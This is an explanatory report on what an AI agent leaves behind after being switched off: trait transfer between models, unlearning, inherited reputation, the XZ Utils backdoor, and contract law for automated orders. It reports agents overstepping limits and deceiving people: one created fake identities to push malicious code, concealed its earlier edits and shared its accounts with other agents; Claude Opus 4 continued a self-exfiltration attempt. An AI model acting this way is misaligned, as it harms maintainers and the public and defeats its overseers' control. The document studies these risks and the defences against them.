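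Cloud and colleagues reported that the effect required teacher and student to start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. When a copy of the same model learns to reproduce those numbers, its activity shifts the same way. A different model has a different internal arrangement, so the same numbers push it less reliably towards owls.

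Later experiments confirm the effect but show that it is uneven. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) tested three models. In Qwen, a student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for a control student whose teacher had no such preference. Ministral showed almost no effect with any trait. Some students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favoured.

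The training method matters as much as the model. Many developers save money by using LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA and on the exact wording around a question. One of their student models named the wolf 50% of the time with the standard opening instruction from its training and 13% of the time without it, compared with 9% before training.

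Feng, Springer and colleagues corrected part of that account in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). They trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student with the smallest possible adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change. With vastly more data, the second kind of student could also acquire the preference, so full training doesn't guarantee safety.

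The requirement for a shared base model is also less strict than it first seemed. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied small models' starting weights, training data, size and design. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among those students. When their designs differed, only 14% did, and their median increase was 2.5 points.

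*Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a useful skill can also pass from one model to another through text. A model trained to count letters wrote answers to ordinary instructions. A copy of that model from before it learned to count letters was trained on such answers and reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters, 32.5 points higher than before. A model from another company reached 9.5%, no better than its control, although it could learn the skill when trained on it directly.

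All of these students trained on thousands of examples from a single teacher, whereas an agent's articles would be mixed with text by millions of other authors. The agent's own logs are a more realistic danger, because an operator who replaces the agent might train its successor on them, often with the same base model and an adapter. If the invented agent's 100,000 conversations averaged 2,000 tokens, the logs would contain 200 million tokens, as many as all the documents in *Shallow Beliefs*. Even if the operator removed every conversation in which the agent said something objectionable, the successor might still pick up the tendency behind those statements.

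An agent's descriptions of itself may be especially risky. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which made it misbehave more broadly. Training the original GPT-4.1 on what the altered model had written about itself made the original misbehave too, mainly in tasks where it acted as an agent. Similar text from an unaltered model had no comparable effect.

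### Agents persuaded by other agents

An agent can also influence another agent's work without changing that agent's weights. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuading an agent on one subject affects its later work on an unrelated task, an effect they call persuasion propagation. They asked an agent for its position on a controversial topic, presented the opposing case and asked it to commit to that position. The agent then wrote code or researched a subject on the web. For comparison, other agents first had a neutral conversation of the same length or no conversation.

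Web research took 56% longer after the persuasive conversation than after the neutral one, about 96 seconds instead of 61. But it took 83 seconds with no conversation, so much of the gap exists because the neutral conversation made the agent faster. In coding, the neutral conversation made the agent slower. It took 51 seconds, compared with 25 after the persuasive conversation and 21 with none. Agents that had changed their position also behaved much like those that hadn't. The experiment shows that earlier conversation can affect later work, but provides little evidence that a changed opinion was the cause.

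Telling agents what they believed immediately before the task had a clearer effect. Agents told that they believed a claim made an average of 3.2 web searches, compared with 4.4 for agents told that they disbelieved it. These were small models, mainly GPT-4.1 nano. The researchers restarted the agent after every trial, so nothing could carry over to a new session the way a saved note would.

An agent may read the same saved note each time it starts work, even if the agent that wrote it has gone. Models may trust such notes too much, particularly when the notes appear to be their own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4 read a record suggesting it had already begun copying itself out of the company's control. The model generally continued the attempt, which Anthropic described as excessive deference to "a past instance of itself".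 An operator can keep a replacement agent from inheriting a plan this way by deleting or reviewing the old agent's notes before the replacement starts, but notes left in other companies' systems are harder to find.

### Removing what a model has learned

The surest way to remove a text's influence on a model is to retrain the model without the text or any copy or quotation of it. This is rarely practical. Each of the small models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a specialised AI chip, and leading models need far more.

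Researchers have therefore developed unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that selective forgetting is possible but most methods sacrifice some practicality, completeness or robustness. A model may stop repeating a passage but still reveal what it learned when asked in another way.

Someone also has to identify what the model should forget. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studied requests to stop a model reproducing particular songs and books. A person making such a request usually doesn't know which documents, quotations and near-copies in the training data taught the model the words. When the researchers chose the data with the final test in mind, they suppressed the requested text almost completely, but the model also got worse at reproducing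 other material and, in some cases, at general tasks. The test depends on a song or book having fixed wording, so nobody could run it for a slight change in attitude that a model picked up from an agent's articles.

Even a successful removal may not last. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that current tests of models can't establish that information is also gone from connected databases, memories and tools, or that it will stay gone after the next update. After a developer removes a false claim from a model's weights, the model might find it again in a saved note or through live search. If the weights are public, copies that other people have already downloaded will still contain the claim.

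## Reputation and trusted positions

An agent's reputation is how other people expect it to behave, based on its record. Unlike a web page, which can influence people and models that don't know who wrote it, a reputation affects people only if they recognize the name it is attached to. A maintainer who has accepted thirty good fixes from one account will probably read the next one less closely. Sometimes people also give the account a position that lets it, for example, approve other people's changes.

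A cut-off agent can no longer use its reputation or trusted positions. The maintainer may think well of it for years, but it can't submit another fix. The reputation remains a source of power only if someone else can use it. The operator may still have the password, or may run a newer system under the same name. People the agent recommended may keep the access they got that way. Under contract law, the operator may also have to keep promises that outsiders reasonably thought the agent was authorized to make. An attack on someone else's reputation, such as MJ Rathbun's on Scott Shambaugh, can keep doing harm without anyone taking over from the agent, because the text stays online.

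### What a name is worth to its next owner

*Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) explains that economists treat reputation as an asset because buyers often use it to choose sellers. To measure the value of a name alone, researchers need the same person to sell the same goods under different names.

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment with a dealer in vintage postcards, who was also a co-author. On eBay, an auction site, buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale. The dealer had a score above 2,000, with a single negative rating. He created seven new seller names with no ratings and prepared 200 matched pairs of postcard lots. A random draw decided which lot in each pair he would sell under his old name and which under a new one. Both lots had the same starting price and service.

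Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more under the old name, or about $1.23 on a typical lot. Under the old name, 63% of lots sold, compared with 56% under the new ones. The evidence for a premium is fairly weak, since the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 19%. Earlier customers made up a larger share of the bidders under the dealer's old name, so some of the premium may have come from people who remembered him.

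The dealer treated all his customers equally well, so the premium came from the name. Anyone who took over the account could have earned that premium, at least until their own conduct showed up in the ratings. A short record seems to have been worth very little. None of the new names received more than 17 positive ratings during the twelve-week experiment, and those ratings made no measurable difference to what buyers would pay.

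A seller can also escape a bad reputation by opening a new account, although that account starts with no reputation. In a smaller second experiment, buyers didn't pay measurably less to new sellers with one or two negative ratings. After a cut-off, an operator can likewise abandon an agent's name if its reputation is bad or keep the name if its reputation is good.

Names can change owners without customers knowing. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name and finds that, if customers can't see changes of owner, there will always be a market for names. In this model, good sellers can't be the only buyers of good names. If customers believed they were, they would pay more to anyone with a good name, so bad sellers would want to buy one too. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) presents a later version of the model, in which the price of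 a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

The economist David Kreps suggested that owners who can sell their name have a reason to protect it even when they are about to retire. Filipovich (2000) examined this idea in several model economies and found that trade in names did not improve what buyers received and could make it worse.

An operator can replace the model behind an agent's account while keeping the account's name and history. Some GPT-4o users noticed when OpenAI passed their conversations to another model, but many of them had talked with GPT-4o for months. A software maintainer who sees only an account name and a proposed change has much less evidence that the model has changed.

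### Two years of good work on XZ Utils

The best-known case of someone earning trust to abuse it involved a human attacker, or perhaps a group. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small improvement, and more followed. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), these early contributions look harmless even in hindsight.

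In spring 2022, two other accounts began complaining about slow progress and urging Collin to hand the project to someone else. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. The people complaining were probably made up, since many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet.

By the end of December 2022, fourteen months after the first contribution, Jia Tan could change the code directly. The Intercept (2024) reported that a co-maintainer could do this without anyone's approval. Jia Tan also began publishing the project's official releases, received reports from Google's automated testing service and eventually gained control of the website. In February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux machines without logging in. Andres Freund,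 a software developer, discovered it about five weeks later, before it had spread widely.

GitHub suspended Jia Tan's account within hours of the public warning. The attacker could no longer use the account, but more than two years of work was still in place, and several people had to deal with it.

| What Jia Tan had influenced | What others did after the discovery |
|---|---|
| The project's code | Collin began reversing Jia Tan's changes |
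| Published releases | Debian, a version of Linux, returned to an older release |
| The website | Collin moved it back to an address he controlled |
| Machines that had handled the software | Debian stopped building software so that it could rebuild them |

It was hard to find a version that was certainly safe. Debian returned to release 5.4.5, but that also dated from Jia Tan's time in charge, since the last release Collin had made himself was 5.4.1. Other accounts needed checking too. One, under the name Hans Jansen, was used in 2023 to contribute code that the backdoor later relied on, and again in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt the newest release.

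GitHub made the checking harder by suspending the whole project and Collin's account. Boehs complained in *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor* (2024) that people could now examine the changes only in copies kept elsewhere. Twelve days after the public warning, Colomar was still searching the project's history for clues to the attacker's identity (*Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, 2024).

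The invented agent would leave its software project with a similar problem. It earned its trusted role in less than 60 days, compared with fourteen months for Jia Tan. If it approved 10 changes a day for 60 days, the project would have 600 to review, which would take 300 hours at half an hour each.

Reviewing a random sample of 100 of the 600 changes would take 50 hours, but it would miss a single planted change five times out of six. Even if 16 of the 600 were bad, the sample would miss all of them about one time in twenty. Random checks are much better at revealing a habit of careless approval than at finding one deliberate act. Removing everything the agent approved would be quicker than reviewing it all, but it would remove good fixes and might break later work that depends on them.

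### The agent with invented supporters

In July 2026, an AI agent used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. It tried to get the code accepted within days, whereas Jia Tan had taken more than two years to do the same.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was testing how well agents, including this one, could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

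In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to persuade one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

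The case is good evidence that an agent may try this without anyone telling it to deceive people, but it provides very little evidence about how often such attempts would succeed. Most of the 19 actions came from one connected effort by one agent, so they shouldn't count as 19 separate failures, and a single refusal is compatible with almost any success rate.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' misuse filters and not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quoted, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

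The refusal is only partly reassuring. AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because it depended on people being alert and not on a technical barrier. Mitchell (2026) reported in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that the case had led security specialists to warn against approval processes that rely on one person's judgement. XZ Utils had relied on one overworked maintainer. The test also did not cover the slower approach, in which an agent does good work for a year before misusing its position.

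One agent also posted public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. The accounts were too new to have much of a reputation, but another agent could take over an established account in the same way, even after an operator had stopped the first agent. AISI and GitHub worked together to remove what remained and to notify the users the agent had contacted.

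### When a leading scientist dies

If nobody takes over the agent's name, its reputation may still influence people for a while. Nobody has measured this for AI agents, but economists have measured what happens to a research field after a leading scientist dies. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared 3,076 narrow fields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive, excluding the leading scientists' own papers.

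After a scientist died, their former co-authors published about 21% fewer papers in the field than the comparison would predict, while scientists who had never worked with them published about 9% more. Both changes grew over time, and within five years the outsiders' gains had made up for the co-authors' losses. Most of these outsiders had done little or no work in the field before. The increase was greatest among papers that other researchers later cited heavily.

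Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leaders, few of whom had formal power to keep them out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 leaders sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. The co-authors' decline mixes several effects, because they had also lost a colleague who contributed ideas and money. The outsiders' increase is therefore the better measure of how the leaders' standing faded.

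A leader's standing seems to last longer if their allies have positions of their own. In fields led by the more eminent scientists, outsiders' output rose by about 14% where few or none of the leader's co-authors had served on the funding panels, but there was no measurable increase where more of them had. Azoulay and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, because the two groups of fields may differ in other ways. If the same pattern holds in software projects, the people an agent helped to promote could preserve its way of working after it is cut off.

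The scientists had built their standing over whole careers, with an average of 138 papers each. An agent that has worked for 60 days has much less standing, so its influence on who is willing to disagree would probably fade sooner. The study also covers only the life sciences, and Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying its results even to other sciences.

### How to retire a name

The simplest way to stop a successor from inheriting a reputation is to tie each name to one system. A new system then has to build its own record under a new name, as the new sellers on eBay did. This rule disadvantages honest operators, because even a successor that works just as well loses the benefit of the old name. An operator who can replace the model without telling anyone can also easily evade the rule, so the project or website would need some way to check which system is behind an account.

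A name can keep its value after a visible change in who controls it. Customers often stay with a shop under new owners because they expect the owners to protect its good name. But customers can watch the shop more closely for a while, which they have no reason to do if they don't know about the change.

Projects can leave themselves less to review after a cut-off by requiring a second person to approve important changes from the start. They also need a list of everyone the agent recommended or gave access to, since removing the agent's permissions leaves theirs in place. The records should stay available during the review. For example, GitHub could have stopped Jia Tan from acting while leaving the project's history open to read.

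Public notice matters because people who trusted an agent may not know that it has stopped. In its closing post, Foma told readers it would publish nothing more under that name. A fuller notice would include the date of the last action, who controls the accounts now and whether another system will use them. Without one, a maintainer who gets a message from the old account a year later can't tell whether it came from the agent, its replacement or someone who bought the password.

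## Contracts and promises after the agent is gone

When an operator switches off an agent, the contracts made through it normally stay in force. Only a legal person, such as a human or a company, can owe a contractual debt, and an AI system isn't one. Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that forbid recognising AI systems as legal persons. If an agent's order creates a contract, the debtor is the principal, the person or company the agent acted for. The invented agent's principal is its operator, who can still owe money on the 40 orders after the cut-off.

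An order creates a contract only if the parties reached an agreement (formation) and the law treats the agent's messages as the operator's (attribution). If a court applies agency law, which governs acting through others, it will also ask whether the agent had authority and whether that authority had ended.

### How an automated order becomes binding

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute whose section 14 covers contract formation by automated programs. Under the version in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or looked at the terms. A person can also form one with a program, for example by clicking a button they know will complete a purchase. The Minnesota Legislature's *Automated Transactions* has the same rules in almost identical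 words.

This statute defines an "electronic agent" as any program that acts without human review, however simple, so an operator can't escape an order just by proving that nobody read it. The supplier still has to show an offer and an acceptance, and ordinary contract law decides the terms.

A contract can form after the agent is cut off. Suppose the invented agent sends an order on day 59 and the supplier accepts it on day 62. An offer generally stays open until it expires or the person who made it withdraws it, and a withdrawal takes effect only when it reaches the other party. Unless the operator has told the supplier that the order is withdrawn, the acceptance may create a contract that nobody at the operator's company knows about.

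The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025) has the clearest rules on attribution. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws, adopted it in July 2024 and later published it with a guide. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing automated messages. If they haven't, the action is attributed "to the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected result alone does not change this.

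That person may not be the company that provides the AI. According to the guide, a court should look for whoever has the strongest connection to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A business that orders desks through a rented AI service would usually be the buyer, although it might have a separate claim against the provider if the service malfunctioned.

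Under article 8, which countries can leave out, the other party can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Suppose an agent that should order 40 desks orders 4,000. If the supplier knows that the office has 40 employees, the user has a good argument under article 8. If the agent orders 45, the supplier has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the user would probably have to pay.

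### Authority, and how it can outlast the agent

American courts often take their agency rules from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which is a summary of case law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, not a statute. Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act. It has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes the agent is authorised and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did.

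An agent can have apparent authority without actual authority. Suppose the operator privately limits the agent to $5,000 per order, but has paid three earlier invoices of $7,000 from the same supplier without complaint. A fourth order for $7,000 exceeds the limit, but the supplier has good reason to think the operator allows it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that a user's commands, settings and permission switches could be evidence of actual authority. A history of letting the agent do a certain kind of task without stepping in could also be evidence of it.

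A principal can end an agent's actual authority at any time by telling the agent, even after promising not to. Actual authority also ends when the agent dies or, if the agent is a company, when it ceases to exist or has its powers suspended. Cutting off an AI agent closely resembles suspending its powers, although the suspension rule was written for companies.

Section 3.11 reads: "The termination of actual authority does not by itself end any apparent authority". Apparent authority ends only when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still acts with the principal's permission. A supplier who has dealt with the same purchasing account for two months and has not heard that anything changed may reasonably go on believing this.

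Cutting off an agent rarely stops all its orders at once. If the operator ends the agent's authority on Monday but doesn't withdraw its keys until Wednesday, orders the agent places on Tuesday can still be binding. A program that the agent set up may send a scheduled order a week later. A replacement agent, or a person who has obtained the password, may also use the old account.

Under section 2.05, a person can be liable for staying silent even if they never presented the agent as authorised. If they know that others mistakenly believe a deal is on their account and may change their plans as a result, they must take reasonable steps to tell those people. Otherwise they can be liable to anyone who justifiably acted on the mistake.

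### The dispute over agency law and software

The American Law Institute's Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which both agree that the agent will act for the principal and under its control. The agent also owes duties, including loyalty and obedience to lawful instructions. A program can't owe a legal duty, and it is hard to say what its consent would consist of. The Restatement's official comments therefore treat a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. UNCITRAL does too, although the guide to its model law adds that the law is not meant to displace agency law.

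If courts treat the agent as an instrument, its order counts as the operator's own message, even when the agent makes a mistake. The operator's best defence is that the supplier should have noticed the mistake. If courts use agency law instead, the supplier must show that the operator did something to make the agent look authorised. The two approaches give the same result for most ordinary purchases but can differ when an agent makes an unusual deal with a supplier who has never heard from the operator.

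Some lawyers think agency law can handle an AI agent's promises without pretending software is a person. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a business whose chatbot gave a customer an invalid discount code. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The article relies on apparent authority, because what matters is what the business led customers to believe its chatbot could do. The Restatement's wording gives this view some support, since apparent authority can belong to "an agent or other actor".

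Agency law fits AI agents even less well when the agent had no authority at all. A human agent who falsely claims authority can be personally liable to the outsider who relied on the claim, so there is usually somebody to sue. An AI agent has no money and can't be sued. The law is also uncertain outside the United States. Patel (2026), in *Law Of Agency And AI Agent*, raises the related question of whether software can be an agent at all under Indian contract law.

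Recent law points towards holding the human or company responsible, but it doesn't settle when a purchase is binding. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon for its users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court found the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The court therefore lifted an order that had kept the agent off the site.

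That ruling fits the view of an agent as its user's instrument, but it was preliminary and interpreted statutes against computer intrusion. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2026) explains that the court found Amazon unlikely to win its claims under those statutes and sent the case back to the lower court. Ballard Spahr (2026) adds that retailers can still try to enforce their website terms or bring other contract and tort claims.

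California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute leaves other defences in place and doesn't determine which purchases are binding. FBT Gibbons' *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* lists among the open questions who pays when an agent buys the wrong product, accepts the wrong terms or exceeds its authorisation.

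### The airline that blamed its chatbot

The best-known decision on a chatbot's promises is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to another page on the website, which the chatbot's answer linked to, the airline did not accept applications after travel.

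Moffatt bought tickets in both directions for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week of the first purchase. Air Canada refused. It admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

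The tribunal found that the reduced fares would have cost C$979.48 and awarded the difference from what Moffatt had paid, C$650.88. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02. The claim didn't depend on the chatbot still running. If the airline had removed it the day after Moffatt bought the first ticket, the wrong answer would still have caused the same loss.

The decision is a weak precedent for contracts. The tribunal based it on negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong in which someone carelessly gives false information and another person reasonably relies on it. It didn't decide whether the chatbot had bound Air Canada to a new contract. The airline had also failed to produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so a company that produces its terms might do better. The tribunal hears certain small claims, up to C$5,000 according to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation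 Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, and its decisions don't bind the courts. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the case an incremental development of the law on automated tools.

### The exchange that reversed thirteen trades

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned a company's attempt to undo contracts that programs had made with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and supplied about 98% of the standing offers that kept the market going, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program, which lost access to outside prices.

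As offers on the exchange dwindled, the trading company B2C2's software had too few to calculate a price, so it fell back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. Meanwhile, the exchange's software flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. In thirteen trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, compared with about 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

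Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, citing the exchange's terms, which made completed orders irreversible. Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that a notice on its website let it cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The court held that nothing in the contract allowed the cancellation. The programs had made valid contracts even though neither side knew about the trades beforehand, because the parties had chosen to trade this way and had not reserved a chance to review the results.

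On the question of mistake, the court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew between writing the software and the trades. The programmer had chosen the price mainly to protect against unexpected events, and had no idea that the exchange was about to fail. The court also thought that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, rather than about the terms of a trade. Quoine therefore lost on breach of contract, but it defeated B2C2's separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin in trust for it.

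The reversal was itself the breach. Quoine was technically able to restore every balance, but it had no right to do so. An operator cleaning up after an agent could make the same mistake by finding a bad trade in the agent's history and reversing it.

The court tied its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. A language model may give different answers to the same message, and it may offer a price that nobody chose, so it is unclear whose knowledge would count. UNCITRAL considered writing a rule on this and decided to leave it to judges. The court split four to one, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The dissenting judge, Lord Mance, would have let the trades be undone because any reasonable trader would have recognised a fundamental error. Courts outside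 Singapore may find the court's reasoning persuasive, but don't have to follow it.

### What withdrawal costs

An operator can usually pay damages instead of performing a contract. Fuller and Perdue, in *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (1936), distinguished three amounts a court might award. Restitution returns whatever the party in breach received. Reliance damages put the other party back where it was before the promise. Expectation damages put it where it would have been if the promise had been kept, and they are the normal remedy in American and English law.

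Suppose an agent orders shelves from a carpenter for $5,000. Wood and labour will cost the carpenter $3,500, leaving a profit of $1,500. The operator cancels after the carpenter has spent $800 on wood, which is now worth $300. The operator has received nothing, so there is nothing to return. The carpenter's reliance loss is $500. Expectation damages are $2,000, which is that $500 plus the lost profit.

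Fuller and Perdue found it strange that courts compensate people for profits they never had. One of their explanations is that reliance is often hard to prove. The carpenter may have turned down another customer because of the order and have no record of it. Paying the expected profit also compensates for this loss, so people can act on promises without keeping evidence of everything they gave up.

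A promise can have legal force even if it never became a contract. Under the American doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court can enforce a promise if the person making it should have expected someone to rely on it, that person did rely on it, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. The court may limit the award to what the person who relied on the promise lost. If an agent assures a supplier that large orders are coming and tells it to rent a bigger warehouse, the operator might have to cover some of the rent. English law generally allows such a promise to be used only as a defence, so the supplier could not sue on it.

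Courts in these systems order someone to carry out a contract mainly when money would be a poor substitute, as with land or a unique painting. German law instead gives the other party a right to performance by default, though in practice many people choose damages. In *Quoine*, the trial judge declined to order the return of the bitcoin because its price had risen so much since the trades that an order would have caused serious hardship.

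An agent may also have promised its own work, for example by agreeing in the operator's name to monitor a customer's server for a year. If a named human expert dies, the law usually excuses the contract for that person's services. An operator who chooses to switch off an agent probably can't use the same excuse, because the operator caused the problem. The customer could hire someone else and claim the extra cost from the operator.

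### The forty orders

The invented agent placed 40 orders of $5,000 each. By the cut-off, suppliers have delivered ten. The operator owes $50,000 for these and has the goods. The other 30 orders, worth $150,000, are outstanding. The operator cancels all of them, and the suppliers resell the goods for $4,000 each. Under American sales law, a seller who resells reasonably and in good faith can claim

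damages = contract price − resale price + extra costs − costs saved

Each supplier loses $1,000, so the operator owes about $30,000. If storage and finding another buyer add $200 per order, the total rises to $36,000. The suppliers can't claim the full $150,000 outstanding because they still have goods they can sell to other buyers.

How much a supplier can recover depends on what the agent ordered. A supplier with plenty of stock could have sold to both the operator and a second customer, so reselling the goods doesn't make up for the lost order. American law can give such a supplier its lost profit. Goods made to the operator's own design may have no other buyer, and then the supplier can sometimes claim the whole price.

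| The 30 cancelled orders | Calculation | Damages before extra costs |
|---|---|---|
| All resold at $4,000 | 30 × $1,000 | $30,000 |
| Suppliers with ample stock and $1,500 profit per order | 30 × $1,500 | $45,000 |
| Five made to order and unsaleable, 25 resold at $4,000 | 5 × $5,000 + 25 × $1,000 | $50,000 |
| All resold at $5,000 or more by suppliers with limited stock | 30 × $0 | $0 |

If the operator needs the goods anyway, keeping the orders costs nothing extra and can be cheaper than cancelling. The operator should check this first, since an agent that was rightly switched off for something else may still have made sensible purchases.

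### What money does not undo

Damages compensate the other party but don't always restore what the operator had. Suppose a swindler persuades an agent to sell the operator's machine and pays with a cheque that bounces. The operator can cancel the sale and demand the machine back. But if the swindler has already sold it to someone who paid a fair price and knew nothing of the fraud, American law generally lets that buyer keep it. The operator then has only a claim for money against the swindler, who may have disappeared.

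The rule is different if the first buyer had no title at all. A thief normally can't pass on ownership, even to an innocent buyer. Who keeps the machine could therefore depend on whether a sale by an agent without any authority is more like the fraud or the theft. A good-faith buyer several sales later would have little chance of finding out which it was.

People also rearrange their lives and businesses around services that nobody promised to continue. Some users of GPT-4o depended on it for their work, but providers' terms normally let them change or withdraw a model. A customer who planned a year's work around an agent may lose a great deal and have no legal claim. When customers do have a claim, the money arrives after they needed the service. If a wedding caterer cancels because an agent's order for ingredients failed, the caterer can refund the couple but can't supply the meal on the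 day.

Sometimes nobody can find the person responsible for an agent's promise. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, remained anonymous. If the agent had also promised to pay a programmer for fixing a bug, the operator might well have owed the money, since hiding one's identity doesn't cancel a debt, but the programmer would have had nobody to bill. An agent can also make a promise in its own name that no one authorised or appeared to authorise. That promise has no legal force, although the person who received it may have relied on it for weeks.

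### Limits on control by the dead

Death also cuts off human agents and principals, and the law has long-established rules for what continues afterward. An agent's death ends the agent's actual authority. A principal's death does too, but under the American Law Institute's rules, the authority ends only when the agent learns of the death or, for dealings with a particular outsider, when that outsider learns of it. Contracts already made usually continue, and the dead person's estate pays.

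Some legal powers are designed to outlast the person who grants them. For example, a borrower may give a lender the power to sell certain shares if the loan isn't repaid. Because this power protects the lender, the borrower can't simply revoke it, and it normally survives the borrower's death. If an agent had validly granted such a power on its operator's behalf, switching the agent off wouldn't end it.

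Since the seventeenth century, English law has limited how long an owner's wishes can control property. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, a future interest in property is valid only if it is certain to take effect or fail within 21 years after the death of some person alive when it was created. If someone leaves a house "to the first of my descendants to become a doctor", the gift fails from the start, because a descendant might not become a doctor for 200 years. The rule is meant to stop one generation from tying up property that later generations need.

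Lawmakers have since loosened the limit. England now uses a fixed period of 125 years for most new trusts, and many American states have extended or abolished the rule. The traditional period depends on human lives, so keeping an AI agent running would not lengthen it. The rule applies to interests in property, so it wouldn't affect any of the 40 orders. But an agent with access to an operator's wealth could set up a trust that controls that wealth for generations after the cut-off. In a state without the rule, the trust might have no fixed end.

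Time limits on lawsuits matter more for ordinary orders. In most American states, a seller has four years from the breach to sue over a sale of goods, and the contract can shorten this to one year. The operator's legal exposure therefore expires, but long after the agent is cut off.

### Capping the exposure in advance

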